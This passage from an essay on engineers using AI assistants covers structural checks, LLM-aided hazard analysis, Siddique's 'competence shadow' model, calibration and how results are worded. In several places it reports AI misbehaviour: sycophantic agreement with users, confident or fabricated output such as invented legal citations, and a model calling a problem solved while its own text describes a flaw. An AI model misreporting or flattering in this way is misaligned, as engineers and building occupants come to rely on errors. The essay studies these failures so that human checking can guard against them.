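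If an estimate takes two minutes, an engineer would need nearly seven hours to estimate all 200 beams in a building, but only 20 minutes to estimate the ten most important.

Some engineers will still find the step paternalistic. Hullman observes that studies of cognitive forcing can give the impression that people act almost without thinking until a pop-up interrupts them, which overlooks their different reasons for being thoughtless. An engineer who skips an estimate may be careless, but may also be exhausted or have designed 50 identical beams that month. The tool can therefore let engineers skip the step on routine work and record "no prior estimate" in the calculation. Requiring an estimate is easier to justify for a transfer slab, because the building's occupants bear the risk. Rough hand calculations are also a normal part of engineering, so asking for one is less patronising than making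 an engineer watch a 30-second timer.

### When the engineer's own estimate is wrong

An engineer who answers first may become attached to that answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. The extra trust is reasonable if the two judgements are independent, but not if they share a mistake. If the engineer and the assistant both forget the load factors, the engineer might enter 40 to 50 kNm, and the assistant's 45 kNm would then seem to confirm it. The tool should therefore run the same automatic checks whether or not the two answers agree, and should not display agreement as a pass.

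People who have already formed a correct answer can also give it up too easily. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* cites a 2025 study of mental health decisions in primary care. When the AI conflicted with the physicians' initial judgement, the physicians changed their treatment recommendation to match the AI's in nearly two-thirds of cases, sometimes inappropriately.

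For this reason, the tool should present a difference without implying which side is wrong. Suppose an engineer assumes that the ends of the 6 m beam are held rigidly and enters 38 to 48 kNm, while the tool calculates 64.8 kNm for ends that can rotate. A message such as "Your estimate is too low" would encourage the engineer to accept the tool's figure. If the tool instead shows the formulas for the two cases side by side, the engineer can see that the difference comes from the assumed supports.

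None of this helps when an engineer thinks carefully but starts from a false belief. Hullman considers such problems harder than those a pause can solve. A designer who believes a blockwork wall can span like a concrete beam will expect the slab below to need little steel, so a result that is too low won't surprise them. A second engineer's estimate is more likely to expose the belief if they make it separately. Similarly, people in a hazard analysis can each write down the hazards they notice before seeing the AI's list.

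## Using AI in hazard analysis without narrowing the search

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Nobody has the full list of hazards, so an engineer can't check the result the way they would check the 6 m beam. If an AI assistant lists 40 plausible hazards for a new machine, the engineer can judge each one, but can't tell from the list whether it omits two others or 40. The main danger is therefore omission, and automatic checks give little protection against it, because a program can confirm that every entry is complete but can't detect that a hazard is missing.

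The right entries in a hazard analysis depend on where people use the system. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not react to a warning. Experienced engineers also break down the same system in different ways, so two analyses can disagree without either being wrong.

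Engineers use structured methods so that they are less likely to miss hazards. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts use guide words such as "no" or "more" to imagine how each part of a design could deviate from its purpose, and record the causes, consequences and recommendations. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they model the system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

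The choice of method already affects which hazards people find. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that HAZOP's assumptions about what causes accidents are incomplete for today's computer-intensive systems.

In STPA, an unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard, such as an aircraft's automatic braking system applying the brakes during take-off. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios explaining how harm could occur. With so many to write, analysts may be tempted to let an LLM do it.

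### What LLMs contribute to STPA and HAZOP

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early test in which the researchers asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether switching on the heater too early could push the water above 90°C. They rated every word and found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers, but the share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex.

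They limited what ChatGPT looked for by telling it that the only dangerous events were the ones they had listed. In preliminary tests without that statement, ChatGPT mentioned others, such as the water freezing in the tank. They also found that reading ChatGPT's reasons often gave them new ideas, including some that were not in its answer.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) compared ChatGPT with human experts' published STPA analyses of two systems, a car's automatic emergency brake and an electricity network that adjusts its customers' demand. When the researchers asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the experts had found. When they worked through it step by step, the result included all the experts' entries and more. The analysis was most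 complete when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question, but this also took the most time and skill.

This is some of the best evidence that an LLM can find hazards that experts miss. But the experts who did the published analyses did not get a second round of work, so part of the gain may come from the extra human effort. ChatGPT may also have seen the published analyses during training.

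Qi and colleagues also tested different prompts on the electricity system. Compared with a general prompt, one that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct entries by about 6 percentage points but produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct entries per command. A tool maker who measures only the share of correct entries might choose the prompt that misses more hazards.

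Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system, and reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 scenarios as correct and useful. They report that Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) found only about half of the outputs correct with the older GPT-4.

The reviewers seem to have been lenient, though. The prompt included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned those hazards, and the reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful. The study also didn't count the hazards that the LLM left out. In a separate test, GPT-4o matched hazards to the losses they could cause and found some links that the expert-written STPA Handbook had missed.

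In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs fill in HAZOP worksheets from the same piping diagram. Although the worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

LLMs working alone have also tended to focus on component failures. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, when given the STPA Handbook and asked for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite, listed faults such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. None of its entries met the handbook's definition of a hazard as a dangerous state of the system. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, similarly found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when working alone. This is a serious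 weakness because STPA is meant to find accidents in which no component fails but the parts interact unsafely.

Most of these studies used GPT-4o or older models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. A more lasting gap is that none of them measured whether an engineer with an LLM finds more hazards than a similar engineer working alone for the same number of hours.

### The competence shadow

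Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated hazard analysis will find fewer additional hazards than they would have found without it. He calls this narrowing of the search the "competence shadow". For example, an AI trained on general robotics literature might organise a care robot's hazards around mechanical failures and collisions. Even if every entry were right, the engineer might not consider how a confused resident would behave around the robot.

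He describes four mechanisms and gives each a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means no effect.

| Mechanism | What happens | Value in Siddique's example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The AI's categories make it harder to think of hazards outside them | α = 0.8 (80% of hazards remain within reach) |
| Attention | Verifying the AI's entries takes effort away from looking for new ones | β = 0.3 (30% of effort goes to independent search) |
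| Doubt | Engineers drop some hazards because the AI did not list them | η = 0.7 (they keep 70%) |
| Compressed schedule | Managers see a draft within minutes and cut the time for analysis | γ = 0.6 (60% of the time remains) |

Siddique multiplies the values because each mechanism reduces the ability that remains after the others. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so the reviewer keeps about a tenth of their normal ability to find hazards the AI missed.

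These numbers are assumptions, and Siddique states that they do not come from measurements of safety engineering work. The value for attention reflects his estimate that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on verification, which nobody has measured either. Research on automation bias makes the direction of the effect plausible. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, but that experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a hazard analysis.

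### Four workflows and their formulas

Siddique compares four ways to divide the work. For each, he derives a formula for the expected share of all hazards that the engineers and the AI find. He calls these formulas performance bounds, though they give averages. The table simplifies his notation slightly. In his example, one engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Workflow | Who does what | Expected share found | Siddique's example |
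|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Engineers review the AI's list and add to it | *a* + (1 − *a*)[1 − (1 − αβηγ*h*)ᵏ] | 68% |
| Independent, then merged | Engineers and the AI search separately, and a lead analyst merges the lists | 1 − ρ*s* − (1 − ρ)(1 − *h*)ᵏ(1 − *a*) | 88% |
| AI for auxiliary tasks | Engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI formats documents and cross-references standards | *h*(1 − εδ) | 84% |
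| Human first, then AI | An engineer completes an analysis, and the AI then looks for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*)*u*(1 − *r*)*a* | 90% |

The symbols α, β, η and γ are the four values from the previous table. The others are:

- *h* and *a*: the shares of hazards that one engineer and the AI find when each works alone (0.85 and 0.65)
- *k*: the number of engineers
- ρ: how strongly the searchers' misses are linked, from 0 to 1 (0.3)
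- *s*: the probability that everyone misses a hazard because of a shared blind spot (0.4)
- ε: the probability that the AI's auxiliary work spills over into safety reasoning, for example because it merges two hazards while filling in a template (0.03)
- δ: the share of hazards that such a spill affects (0.5)
- *u*: the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts (0.7)
- *r*: how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's search, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) (0.3)

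In the AI-first workflow with one engineer, the AI finds 65 of every 100 hazards. The engineer would normally find 85% of the other 35, or about 30. With only a tenth of that ability left, they find three, which brings the total to 68, 17 fewer than the 85 they would have found alone.

### A worked example with 100 hazards

An invented machine has exactly 100 hazards. An engineer working alone finds 70 of them, and an AI finds 50.

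Suppose the engineer and the AI search separately, and the AI is as likely to find a hazard the engineer missed as any other. The AI then finds half of the engineer's 30 misses, so the merged list has 70 + 15 = 85 hazards. Siddique's formula for independent work gives the same answer, 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, with one engineer and no shared blind spots.

Suppose the engineer sees the AI's list first, and this halves their yield (αβηγ = 0.5). The AI's list contains 50 hazards. Of the other 50, the engineer finds 35% instead of 70%, or 17.5 on average. The total is 67.5, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. The AI-first formula gives the same result, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.675.

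Siddique also derives the point at which an AI-first review by one engineer does as well as the engineer alone:

*a* ≥ *h*(1 − αβηγ)/(1 − αβηγ*h*)

For the invented machine, this is 0.7 × 0.5/(1 − 0.35) = 0.54, so the AI would have to find at least 54 of the 100 hazards. If it still finds only 50, the engineer has to keep at least 57% of their normal yield.

The human-first workflow would also produce 85 hazards if the AI searched freely and the engineer accepted all its new findings. With Siddique's values for those two factors (*u* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.3), it produces 77.

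### Weak points in the comparison

The ranking of the workflows depends heavily on what Siddique assumes about time. His AI-first result includes a 40% cut in the schedule, but his results for the other workflows include none. He says time pressure can also affect the engineer's first analysis in the human-first workflow, but his formula leaves this effect out. If the same cut reduced that engineer's yield from 85% to 51%, the human-first workflow would find only 67% of the hazards, about the same as AI first. Real searches would probably lose less, because people tend to find the obvious hazards early. But a firm that adopts the human-first workflow and still cuts the engineer's time may gain very little.

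Attention matters even more to the AI-first result. With no competence shadow, the pair would find 95% of the hazards. Scope framing lowers this to 89%, and attention then lowers it to 72%. Doubt and the shorter schedule together lower it by only another 4 points. The largest fall comes from assuming that an engineer who spends 30% of their effort on independent search finds 30% of what they would otherwise find. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for the same reason. Reviewing the AI's entries can also suggest new hazards, as Diemert and Weber noticed. But doubling β to 0.6 would raise the AI-first result only to 71%, because the AI in the example is much weaker than the engineer.

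The 88% for independent work assumes three engineers, while the AI-first result assumes one. The independent workflow still finds more when the number of engineers is the same, with 84% versus 68% for one engineer and 88% versus 73% for three. But the AI adds almost nothing when there are three engineers, because they would find nearly 88% without it.

The figure of 84% for one engineer with the AI can't be right if the engineer finds 85% alone, because the merged list contains everything the engineer found. The formula for the 84% subtracts shared blind spots, but the 85% doesn't account for them. If it did, the engineer would find about 78% alone, and the AI would raise that to 84%.

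Siddique also gives the wrong break-even point for his example. He writes that the AI must find at least 74% of the hazards to match the engineer alone, but his formula gives 84%. A firm that relied on the printed figure could approve an AI that makes its analyses worse.

In this theory, an AI that finds more hazards than the engineer can't make the pair do worse than the engineer alone, provided the engineer keeps all its correct findings. But the engineer may still add little if the AI goes first. If the AI found 90% of hazards and the engineer 85%, independent searches with independent misses would leave 1.5% undiscovered, compared with about 9% for AI first with Siddique's values.

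### Whether people and AI miss different hazards

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) is more optimistic about imperfect AI and criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged models unsafe for identifying less than 70% of hazards. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A tired person who finds 50% benefits more from the same AI, since the pair finds 85%. Radpour expects the misses to differ because an AI does not get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine work.

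With Siddique's values, the same 80% and 70% would combine to only 72% if the person saw the AI's list first. The two papers disagree mainly about how much the AI's list affects the person's own search, and neither measured this effect. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous errors arise when people defer to a wrong AI, but assumes people mostly won't defer when the AI only advises or audits. His argument is strongest when the person and the AI search independently.

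People and AI can miss the same hazards even when they search separately. An LLM learns from what people have written, so both may overlook a hazard that nobody has documented. If the AI finds only five of the 30 hazards the engineer missed on the invented machine, the merged list has 75 hazards instead of 85.

Engineers can use independent lists to estimate how many hazards are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate samples, and the same calculation works here. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ valid hazards and share *m* of them, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. If the engineer and the AI miss hazards independently, the engineer's 70 and the AI's 50 have 35 in common, and the estimate is 70 × 50/35 = 100. With the shared blind spots above, they have 45 in common, and the estimate falls to 78. The merged list of 75 would then look almost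 complete although 25 hazards are missing. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one doesn't show that the search is finished. The calculation doesn't work for an AI-first review because the engineer has already seen the AI's list.

### The cost of an independent search

The AI costs very little compared with the engineers' time. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the cheapest model produced a HAZOP worksheet for about one US cent. Siddique gives the example of a manager who cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24 after seeing how quickly the AI works. Keeping the full independent search would take 16 more hours, plus the time to merge the lists.

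Merging can be slow if many of the AI's entries are wrong. One model in the HAZOP study produced an average of 34 scenarios per worksheet. If 19% to 37% are valid, the lead analyst has to reject 21 to 28. Siddique's formulas count only the hazards found, so they leave out the work of rejecting wrong entries. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with a missed hazard. This is reasonable when there are only a few, but an analyst who has rejected 25 entries in a row may reject the next one too quickly.

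The human-first workflow is probably the best default for one engineer with one assistant. It takes about as much of the engineer's time as an independent search, and the AI can look for hazards the engineer missed. The tool could run the AI twice, once without the engineer's list and once with it, so that the list does not limit both searches. For a system that could kill people, paying for a second engineer who works separately also makes sense, since two people with different experience may share fewer blind spots.

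If a firm can't do a full search before using the AI, the engineer could spend the first hour on the parts of the system that are new or that interact with people, because a standard list of hazards is likely to cover the familiar parts better. Using the AI only for formatting and cross-references avoids most of the competence shadow, but the analysis then misses any extra hazards the AI might have identified.

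The tool should keep the engineer's original list and label each entry in the merged list with its origin. If the engineer deletes a hazard that the AI did not list, the tool can prompt the engineer for a short reason. This gives some protection against the doubt Siddique describes, because a colleague can see what the engineer dropped.

A tool can also prompt the engineer to look beyond its own results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) instructs its LLM to ask after each major part what the engineer would add, remove or change, and to name specific areas where it may have missed hazards. Naming specific areas is better than a general disclaimer, but the areas still come from the AI and could also steer the engineer's search. An open question such as "What could go wrong that no category here covers?" avoids that, especially if the engineer answers it before seeing the AI's suggestions.

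### An experiment to test the theory

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers use each workflow while researchers measure their effort, the findings they keep and the hazards they discover independently. Such a study could randomly assign engineers to work alone or use one of the workflows, and give everyone the same number of hours. Adding an AI-first group with 40% less time would isolate the effect of a shorter schedule.

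The hardest part is finding a system whose hazards the researchers know. They could use one with a long but unpublished accident history, so that the LLM could not have learned it in training. They could then add hazards that a separate panel identifies. The reference list of hazards would still be incomplete, but it would be the same for every group.

The most informative measure would be the number of AI-missed hazards that each group finds. Suppose the AI misses 50 hazards and engineers working alone find 35 of them. If the AI-first group also finds about 35, there is no competence shadow. If it finds about 17, the shadow is as strong as in the worked example. Siddique's values for framing, attention and doubt would give only six.

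Screen recordings could show how much time the engineers spend on the AI's entries. Private notes, handed in at the end, could reveal hazards the engineers thought of but left out. The researchers could also delete a few valid hazards at random from the AI's list before some of the engineers see it. If those engineers find the deleted hazards less often than engineers working alone, the reason can't be that the AI missed only the hardest hazards.

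## Wording, confidence and the appearance of authority

Neat formatting can make an incomplete list of 40 hazards look complete, and it can give a calculation report authority it hasn't earned. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe how LLMs imitate experts through citations, structured responses and a confident tone, and warn that users may mistake polish for reliability. Polish is a reasonable clue in a colleague's report, because someone who sets out every load case has usually thought about each one, but an LLM can produce the same layout just as easily for a wrong calculation.

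### Cues that make a wrong answer look right

Length is one of the better-tested cues. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people an LLM's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted the answers with long explanations most and those with no explanation least.

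The longer explanations did not help participants find errors. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be chance. Guessing would give 50%. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old. An engineer reading about beams would probably do better, but perhaps not when reading about an unfamiliar material.

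Errors can also be hard to notice in fluent, well-organised text. In an experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026), 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, medicine or mechanics. The mechanics question asked how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when a force of 4 N pushes it across a frictionless surface. The right answer is 4/2 = 2 m/s², but the wrong version multiplied the two numbers to get 8 and presented the false formula as Newton's second law. Across the three topics, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at an average of 3.63 out of 5 compared with 3.78. The study had no badly written answers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the writing contributed.

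A professional template also makes a document look authoritative. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that an LLM had invented. An invented case citation in the usual format looks the same as a real one, and so does an invented clause number in a calculation report.

False precision makes the inputs seem better known than they are. For the 6 m beam, "64.80 kNm" looks more reliable than "about 65 kNm". But if both loads could be 10% too high or too low, the moment could be from 58 to 71 kNm. The tool can keep the extra digits in the calculation file, where they help someone trace an error, and round the figure in the summary.

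A single answer leaves out the alternatives that the assistant rejected or never considered, and a "compliant" label doesn't show what was checked. The slab in CROSS's Report 886 could have received that label, because the program checked the reinforcement against the wrong forces. None of the experiments above tested templates, extra digits or "compliant" labels, so the argument against these features is based on the information they omit.

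### Putting doubt into words

When an assistant states how sure it is, people adjust their trust in its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted answers with "I am sure" most, those with "I am somewhat sure" less, and those with "I am not sure" least.

Small differences in wording can matter. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

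| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Many writers would use "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably. The rates in the full list are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase had only about 25 responses, so the exact gaps between phrases are uncertain. A tool maker should still choose a few phrases, define them and stop the LLM from varying them.

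*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the more impersonal "There is uncertainty, but..." did.

Phrases that express doubt help only if the doubt is real, and an LLM can invent it. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about two carts that collide and stick together, which must then have the same velocity. The model gave the right answer, but instructions about tone introduced errors in the physics. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that collisions conserve velocity, which is false (they conserve momentum).

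A better method is to match the wording to a separate measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. People's trust then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. They may have recognised a doubtful answer without knowing enough to replace it. The benefit might be larger for engineers, who could look up the missing information, but the simulation can't show this.

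### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Of all the answers marked 80%, about 80% should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |average confidence in group *m* − share correct in group *m*|

Here the answers are grouped by similar confidence, with *n*ₘ answers in group *m* and *N* in total. Suppose an assistant marks 100 calculations as 95% certain and gets 90 right, then marks another 100 as 70% certain and gets 80 right. The error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. This figure doesn't show that the assistant was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

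Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an engineer find errors. The same assistant got 170 of the 200 calculations right. If it had marked all 200 as 85% certain, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores would not show the engineer which 30 were wrong. A useful score must also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

The models in the Steyvers study had information of this kind that was missing from their explanations. The researchers calculated a score from the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher score about 75% to 78% of the time. For people who read the model's ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers describing a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

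Showing a score can also mislead. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some answers carried a sign of high confidence (such as "85%") and others of low confidence (such as "30%"), regardless of whether they were right. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did. The signs had similar effects on right and wrong answers, so a badly calibrated score would make some errors more believable.

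The indicator's format made only small differences, and the ratings were often no different from those for an answer with no indicator. Percentages earned less initial trust than a plain "high" or "low" label, although most of the eight AI users interviewed had said they preferred percentages. The experiment collected opinions about a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether people would have checked more.

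A more basic problem was that people in the interviews disagreed about what the score meant. Some read it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. An engineer who reads "95%" that way will check less than one who expects one error in every 20 calculations.

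An engineering tool should therefore show what its score covers. "In our last 400 beam checks with complete inputs, 396 were right" is clearer than "99% confident" because it shows the engineer that the figure may not apply to a beam with missing inputs. The tool maker has to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes. Even a well-calibrated score for the calculation would not have covered the modelling error in the CROSS slab.

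### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting can show an engineer where to look in a ten-page calculation, which a single score can't do, but only if it marks the right places. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight in computer code. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three AI-written programs, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlighting.

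One version highlighted the pieces of text that the AI had given a low probability as it wrote. The other highlighted pieces that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both marked about the same amount of text, but in different places. In one program, the AI had added an unwanted "0" to every result. The highlights based on earlier corrections marked only that "0", while those based on probability marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

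According to Warren and colleagues' summary, highlighting the code that people were likely to edit helped programmers finish faster, and they preferred it. But six people had to correct the program first to produce these highlights, so a real tool would have to predict those corrections. The highlights were also incomplete. Deleting the "0" fixed every tested case, but the program still failed in one case that the tests did not cover.

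Villavicencio and colleagues tested similar displays on written answers. They had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an LLM that was wrong on four of them. A control group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreed with the LLM | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
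|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Shaded words | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |
| Scores for each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| One score | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |

No display improved accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the LLM more often, and the diagram made them check outside sources less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the tool. If so, people relied on the diagram's scores instead of outside evidence, and those scores came from the same LLM as the answer. The displays differed in appearance as well as in level of detail, so detail may not explain all of the differences in the results.

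Shading by word probability is particularly unsuited to calculations. An LLM may give "adequate" and "sufficient" similar probabilities, though the choice between them doesn't matter, and give a high probability to a wrong load factor of 1.0. It makes more sense to highlight inputs without a source, unconfirmed assumptions and values that conflict with a drawing. Ordinary software can find many of these. The tool should also state that unmarked lines may contain errors, because otherwise engineers may read only the coloured ones.

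### Evidence for and against several options

An assistant can avoid presenting one answer as settled by helping the engineer compare several. Miller proposed this approach, called "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to explore. The system presents evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any.

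Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version around "weight of evidence", which is usually the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of a piece of evidence if an option is true divided by its probability if the option is false. If a certain bolt pattern is ten times as common in beam connections that can rotate as in rigid ones, its weight is log₁₀ 10 = +1 for "can rotate" and −1 for "rigid". People who used this approach made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they rejected correct advice slightly more often.

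A later test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, found no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. Both results can be right, because evidence helps only people who read it, and comparing options takes more effort than accepting one.

This effort is easiest to justify for modelling choices with a few clear options. For the 6 m beam, the tool could list the details in the connection drawing that suggest free ends and those that suggest rigid ones. It doesn't need to present evidence for and against arithmetic such as 6²/8 = 4.5.

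### Critiques of the engineer's work

The assistant can also question the engineer's reasoning. If an engineer assumes rigid ends, it might ask which part of the connection resists the 43.2 kNm that this assumption puts on each support. The engineer can answer that from a drawing, whereas a general question like "Have you considered other support conditions?" is much easier to dismiss.

There is less evidence for such challenges than for confidence wording. The questions that Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested had no clear effect on over-reliance. The diagrams in the Villavicencio study also included arguments against the LLM's answer, and people who saw the diagrams did less outside checking. A critique that misses the main fault can still make work look well tested.

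LLMs also tend to agree with their users, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this can reinforce existing beliefs. A tool could reduce the risk by sending the calculation to the critic without saying who wrote it or which answer the engineer prefers. The tool should also raise only a few challenges, so that engineers keep reading them.

### General disclaimers and specific doubts

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers despite these notices, but they also cite a study in which statements about an LLM's limitations reduced excessive trust.

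Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 calculations, of which 100 are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a notice, each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the assistant raises a specific doubt about 60 of the wrong calculations and 45 of the 900 right ones. A calculation with a doubt then has a 60/105 = 57% chance of being wrong, so it deserves attention. The chance for the other calculations falls to 40/895 = 4.5%.

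A specific doubt should also name something the engineer can check. One low-confidence answer in the Warren experiment included a warning about possible "disagreement in the math world" over how to calculate acceleration. Nobody disputes Newton's second law, so this warning would lead a reader to look for the problem in the wrong place. A warning such as "This formula multiplies force by mass; the usual one divides" would direct the reader to the error.

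### Rewriting "The beam is adequate"

Suppose the assistant has checked the stronger version of the 6 m beam, which can resist 75 kNm, but the request and the floor drawing imply different variable loads. "The beam is adequate" hides the conflict. A better reply would be:

| Part of the reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | **Open: two values for the variable load** |
| Result | At 6 kN/m, the beam passes in bending (65 of 75 kNm, 86%). At 9 kN/m, it fails (at least 113%). |
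| Conflict | The request implies a 2.4 m strip of floor. The drawing shows beams 3.6 m apart, which gives 9 kN/m. |
| Assumptions | The ends can rotate. The floor stops the top edge from buckling sideways. No drawing confirms either. |
| Most sensitive input | Span. With the other inputs unchanged, the beam fails above about 6.45 m. |
| Not checked | Shear, deflection and the steel section data |
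| Next step | Confirm the beam spacing. |

The second result includes the words "at least" because a wider strip of floor also weighs more, so the permanent load of 4 kN/m would probably rise.

The beam check is most sensitive to the span, because the moment grows with the square of the span. A span only 8% longer would use up the beam's capacity, while the variable load would have to rise by 25%, to 7.5 kN/m, to do the same. But an engineer can usually read the span from a drawing with confidence, and the load is already in dispute. The reply therefore needs to state both the sensitivity to each input and the conflict over the load.

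The status is the most important line because a busy engineer, or the next program in a chain, may read nothing else. Ordinary software should set it by fixed rules:

- **Open** if a contradiction remains, a check has failed or a required check has not run.
- **Conditional** if every required check has passed but an assumption still needs confirmation.
- **Complete** if neither applies, followed by the scope, as in "Complete: bending strength only".

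The LLM should be able to add a contradiction, but only the engineer should be able to close it, by choosing a value and giving a source. As long as the contradiction reaches the software, this stops a model from reporting a problem as solved when its own prose describes a flaw. The form therefore needs a separate field for contradictions, and the tool can send a second request that compares the field with the prose. A contradiction that nobody notices will still go unrecorded, which is another reason to state the scope next to "Complete".

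### When to state a result plainly

Raising too many doubts can be as unhelpful as raising too few. If the assistant in the earlier example questioned 450 of its 900 right calculations and 60 of its 100 wrong ones, only 12% of the questioned calculations (60 of 510) would be wrong, barely more than the 10% of all calculations. Engineers would either ignore the doubts or waste time checking sound work.

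In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct answers more often. An LLM can be too cautious as well as too confident. In the Steyvers study, the confidence scores for trivia answers were somewhat too low.

Warren and colleagues nevertheless suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. In their experiment, people lost more trust when a confident answer turned out to be wrong, and following bad advice usually does more harm than ignoring good advice. This is a good argument for caution about a transfer slab, but a weaker one for hedging a unit conversion, such as 6 m to 6,000 mm, where adding "likely" doesn't help the engineer.

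A reasonable rule is for the tool to express doubt only when it can name the cause and what would resolve it. Once the engineer has confirmed the 2.4 m strip and both assumptions, the reply can read, "The beam passes in bending at 86% of its capacity." Adding "however, results may vary" would only make that sentence less informative.

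## Responsibility, independent checking and records

Even a clearly worded result needs an engineer to take responsibility for it. In the US, licensed engineers seal their documents to show that they take this responsibility. Professional bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible when an AI assistant drafts the work, but they differ on what the engineer must do before signing.

### NSPE Case 24-2

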